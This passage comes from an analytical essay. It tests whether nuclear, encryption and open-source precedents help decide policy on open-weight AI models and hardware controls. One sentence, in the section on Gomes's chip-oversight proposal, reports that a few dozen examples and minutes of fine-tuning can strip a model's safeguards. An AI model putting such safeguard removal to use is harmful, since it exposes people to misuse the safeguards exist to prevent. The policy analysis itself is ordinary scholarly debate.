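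Her central finding is that scholars use nuclear history in three ways that do not depend on a close similarity between nuclear technology and AI. They borrow concepts from it, as when Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with one of a patent race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. They also draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead may fail for the same reason. Finally, they use it to widen the range of options that people will discuss. In the 1940s, serious officials proposed giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities, which makes it harder to dismiss an equally drastic proposal for AI as absurd.

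Hatz included only works that draw recommendations from nuclear history, which favours this result. Someone who concluded that nuclear history teaches nothing about AI would probably not have drawn any, so their work would have been left out. Her review is good evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but not of how often it helps.

### Which objections defeat more than copying

Hatz collects several objections. AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. It is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop most of it, and people disagree about its risks. It also changes quickly and unpredictably.

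The objection that model weights are digital is strongest against proposals to copy nuclear policy, because the methods used to account for plutonium cannot detect that someone has copied a file. The objection about private companies is weaker, because governments regulated private companies in the encryption and telephone cases, and a treaty can require its members to regulate their own companies.

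Critics who stress that AI is general-purpose often contrast it with nuclear technology, whose peaceful and dangerous uses they say are easy to tell apart. Röhrlich replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about which uses were peaceful. India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful, is an example. AI's generality is still an argument against nuclear-style licensing, since the world has only a few hundred power reactors, while licensing every AI model would affect much of the economy.

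Nuclear history can still supply warnings despite these differences, because a warning often consists of pointing out a difference. But this makes the comparison suspiciously hard to refute, since a nuclear policy that suits AI counts as a model and one that doesn't counts as a lesson. A warning is worth having only if people could not have worked it out from the properties of AI alone. They can work out without nuclear history that counting files will not reveal a theft, but they need history to see how slowly an inspection system can adapt. The IAEA took forty years to adopt the Additional Protocol. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* treats the speed at which AI spreads as its main difference from nuclear technology, so forty years would be far too long for AI.

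Concepts are more vulnerable because they carry assumptions. Hatz's main example is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an adaptation of nuclear deterrence in which states are deterred from racing for dominance by the threat that rivals would sabotage their data centres. This assumes that a state can tell when a rival is close to a breakthrough, so the objection that AI is hard to detect applies to the concept as well as to any policy based on it. The concept also does not apply to published weights, which are not confined to one data centre.

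The dispute about risk most weakens the third use. Proposals for international control of the atom seemed reasonable in 1946 partly because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Citing them to make drastic controls on AI respectable assumes a comparable danger, which is what people disagree about. Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and several of those involved doubted that they could. This shows that there was less agreement in the 1940s than people assume, but it is not evidence about AI. More direct evidence comes from developers' reports and government testers. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, both now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. That justifies preparation, but the danger is much less certain than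 the danger of nuclear weapons was after Hiroshima.

### How each side chooses its comparison

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that dozens of companies signed in July, opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rejected comparisons of AI with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press because they "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI". They compared it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology instead.

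Each side picked the precedent that highlights what it already thought most important, either the benefits of sharing or the scale of possible harm. That is not dishonest, but a comparison chosen for its emphasis is not evidence that the emphasis is right. It can also draw attention away from other problems. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on the military use of commercial AI models for surveillance and targeting, blames a preoccupation with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for policies that focus on computing thresholds and the release of weights.

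The open-source comparison has a more specific weakness. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that open-source programmers share the human-readable code from which they build a program. Anyone can correct a fault and offer the correction to the original project, or use the code to build something different, as Apple did with the core of its Mac operating system. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 but not the training data, so no outsider could have used the weights to build Llama 3. Outsiders can find a model's faults by testing it, but they can often only guess at the causes.

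The companies' claim that wider scrutiny makes AI safer is therefore more convincing for finding faults than for repairing them. Nobel and colleagues add that the missing data could also make a model harder to adapt for harmful purposes than a fully open-source one.

### The argument from encryption

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, compares weights with encryption in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper that shares its title with the LessWrong post about the export rule. His argument runs roughly as follows:

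1. Export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace, but the American controls on encryption failed because people could copy the code.
2. Model weights are also files that people can copy, so they resemble encryption more than centrifuges.
3. Restricting their distribution will therefore contain them poorly, and governments should control the hardware instead.

The first premise is only partly true, because the encryption controls failed against free programs but restrained commercial ones for years. The second is true of published weights, but before publication the developer can guard the machines that hold them. The conclusion therefore holds for models already in circulation, but it does not follow that a government would fail to stop one of its own developers from publishing the next one.

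Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards channels that are harder to monitor. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But these were employers' bans on tools that anyone could still access, so the survey provides little evidence about what people would do if a developer had never published a model.

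His point about unequal access is stronger. In 2024 researchers found that the large cloud companies had public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and offered the chips that AI models need in 30 of them. Elsewhere, an organisation that wants to keep its data in its own country may have little choice but to download a model small enough for its own computers. This is a drawback of restricting open weights, whether or not weights resemble encryption.

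For hardware, Gomes turns to the nuclear precedent and proposes oversight modelled on the IAEA. New chips would keep a tamper-proof record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines, and report regularly to an authority. He criticises the European Union's AI Act because removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to reach the act's thresholds. His own proposal has the same problem, since it records only large training runs. By his account, a few dozen examples and several minutes of fine-tuning can remove the safeguards, so any threshold low enough to catch this would also catch an enormous amount of harmless work. Chips are also harder to contain than the first premise suggests. Gomes himself mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025.

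He accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme abilities, so his position is compatible with a ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous ones.

### The argument from weapons of mass destruction

Such a ban is what Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors want. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote. Their case can be set out in four steps:

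1. Governments restrict the materials and knowledge needed for weapons of mass destruction, and this has helped to make catastrophes rare.
2. An AI model with the skills of an expert virologist could help terrorists to engineer a dangerous pathogen.
3. Once a developer publishes such a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them.
4. Countries should therefore agree to prohibit the release of weights above that level of ability.

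The third premise is well supported. The first is plausible, but such weapons are also difficult to make and few groups have tried. Controls on materials have worked better than controls on knowledge, and model weights are more like knowledge than materials. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a source of lessons, but the convention did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

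The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which only tests can settle. A model that answers questions like a virologist does not give its user a virologist's practical skill, so testers would need to measure how much more people can do in a laboratory with its help. If the model helped them a lot, the second and third premises would make a strong case for a ban without any nuclear history. Nuclear history could not replace the second premise if tests showed that the model helped only a little.

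History is more useful for judging whether rival governments might agree. The United States paid to secure nuclear and chemical materials in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China would see dangerous AI the same way. The example is encouraging but not a close parallel, because Russia did not have to stop its companies from releasing a popular product.

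Their proposal also resembles nuclear governance less than the comparison suggests. It would leave most open-weight models alone. They want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider it implausible to keep weights from a superpower. They doubt that nuclear-style licensing would suit AI safeguards, because good practice can change every year. Instead, they suggest making developers partly liable for serious misuse.

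One proposal is for governments to track advanced chips the way they track enriched uranium. Its main evidence is a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and the model's performance on standard tests. That explains why chips matter to someone training a model, but a terrorist who downloads a model does not need to train it. Gomes starts from the opposite comparison but reaches much the same hardware controls, which have the same difficulty with a person who alters a small published model at home.

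### Few cases, famous cases and many causes

Even a well-chosen comparison rests on very little data. Hatz notes Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about drawing conclusions from a single case, and Ord's warning that one cannot tell from history what would otherwise have happened. Adding cases only partly helps, because six cases can cover at most six of the 32 possible combinations of answers to five yes-or-no questions about a technology. The cases are also not fully independent, since the scientists who argued about H5N1 worked in a field whose safety rules grew out of Asilomar.

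A handful of cases cannot show how often a policy works, but one success is enough to refute the claim that it never does. The DNA pause of 1974 disproves the idea that competing scientists will never hold back voluntarily. Records from a case also provide evidence that a count of outcomes would not include, such as Joliot's explanation of why he rejected Szilard's plan.

Another problem is that people tend to remember cases because of how they ended. Asilomar is famous partly because the feared hazards never appeared, and PGP partly because the government backed down. Secrecy that works attracts much less attention. The US government has secrecy orders in force on several thousand patent applications under a 1951 law, and few people could name an invention they cover. A list of famous cases may therefore make secrecy look less effective than it is. It may also make new technologies look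 more dangerous than they are, since few historians study unregulated technologies that did no harm.

Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing cases before they look at the outcomes and by including dull ones. Röhrlich mentions the international telegraph union of 1865 and the rules for civil aviation, and several works Hatz reviewed also compare AI with other regulated industries. But researchers cannot include cases whose records are still secret.

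Most of the outcomes also had several causes, such as alliances and inspections in the nuclear case, and foreign competition and lawsuits in the encryption case. Motives were mixed too. Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace partly to draw attention away from the military uses of nuclear energy, and that governments later adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. The IAEA's long survival is therefore poor evidence that it had the best possible design.

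Comparisons within a case are more reliable than comparisons between cases, because more of the circumstances stay the same. Netscape's browser and PGP, for example, came under the same export rules in the same years, but the rules restrained only Netscape. This difference is better evidence about who obeys an export rule than any comparison between encryption and uranium, which differ in almost every respect.

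### Dissidents and private models

One argument for open weights doesn't depend on precedent. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident who needs AI to plan the next day's protest before dawn. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her requests, her government can ask the company for them, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. She also may not have a bank card that the company accepts. A model on her own computer avoids all of these problems.

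Gladstein's foundation has trained dozens of activists to use AI assistants. He describes apps they have made for the families of political prisoners, and tools for communicating when the internet is down. The comparison with encryption is strongest here, because PGP also protected people from governments that wanted to read their messages. Open weights also have a marginal benefit in this case, since a conventional hosted service cannot offer the same privacy.

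Gladstein is right about privacy, but a dissident organising a protest does not need a model that can help with a virus. She could still download a harmless model under either the safety tests that Anthropic wants or the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose. This is a stronger reply to Gladstein than pointing out that dictators can download the same models, because most dictators can obtain AI in other ways and the dissident often cannot.

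The dissident also needs a model that fits on her own machine. She is unlikely to own the hardware to run one as large as Kimi K3, and a company that hosted it could read her requests much as OpenAI could. She would therefore lose little at present if a rule barred the release of only the largest and most dangerous models.

Restricting the release of powerful models might harm activists more later than it does now. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants that activists need. Developers often improve small models by training them on the answers of large ones, so with fewer large open models, the small ones might improve more slowly. Protecting a phone from police spyware also requires a good deal of knowledge about how to break into one, so some useful skills are dangerous too. Epoch AI found that models for consumer hardware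 catch up with the frontier within about a year, which suggests that a model on a dissident's own computer could eventually exceed whatever limit a government sets. Tests could measure the danger, but the government would still have to decide how much risk its own citizens should accept to help people living under other governments.
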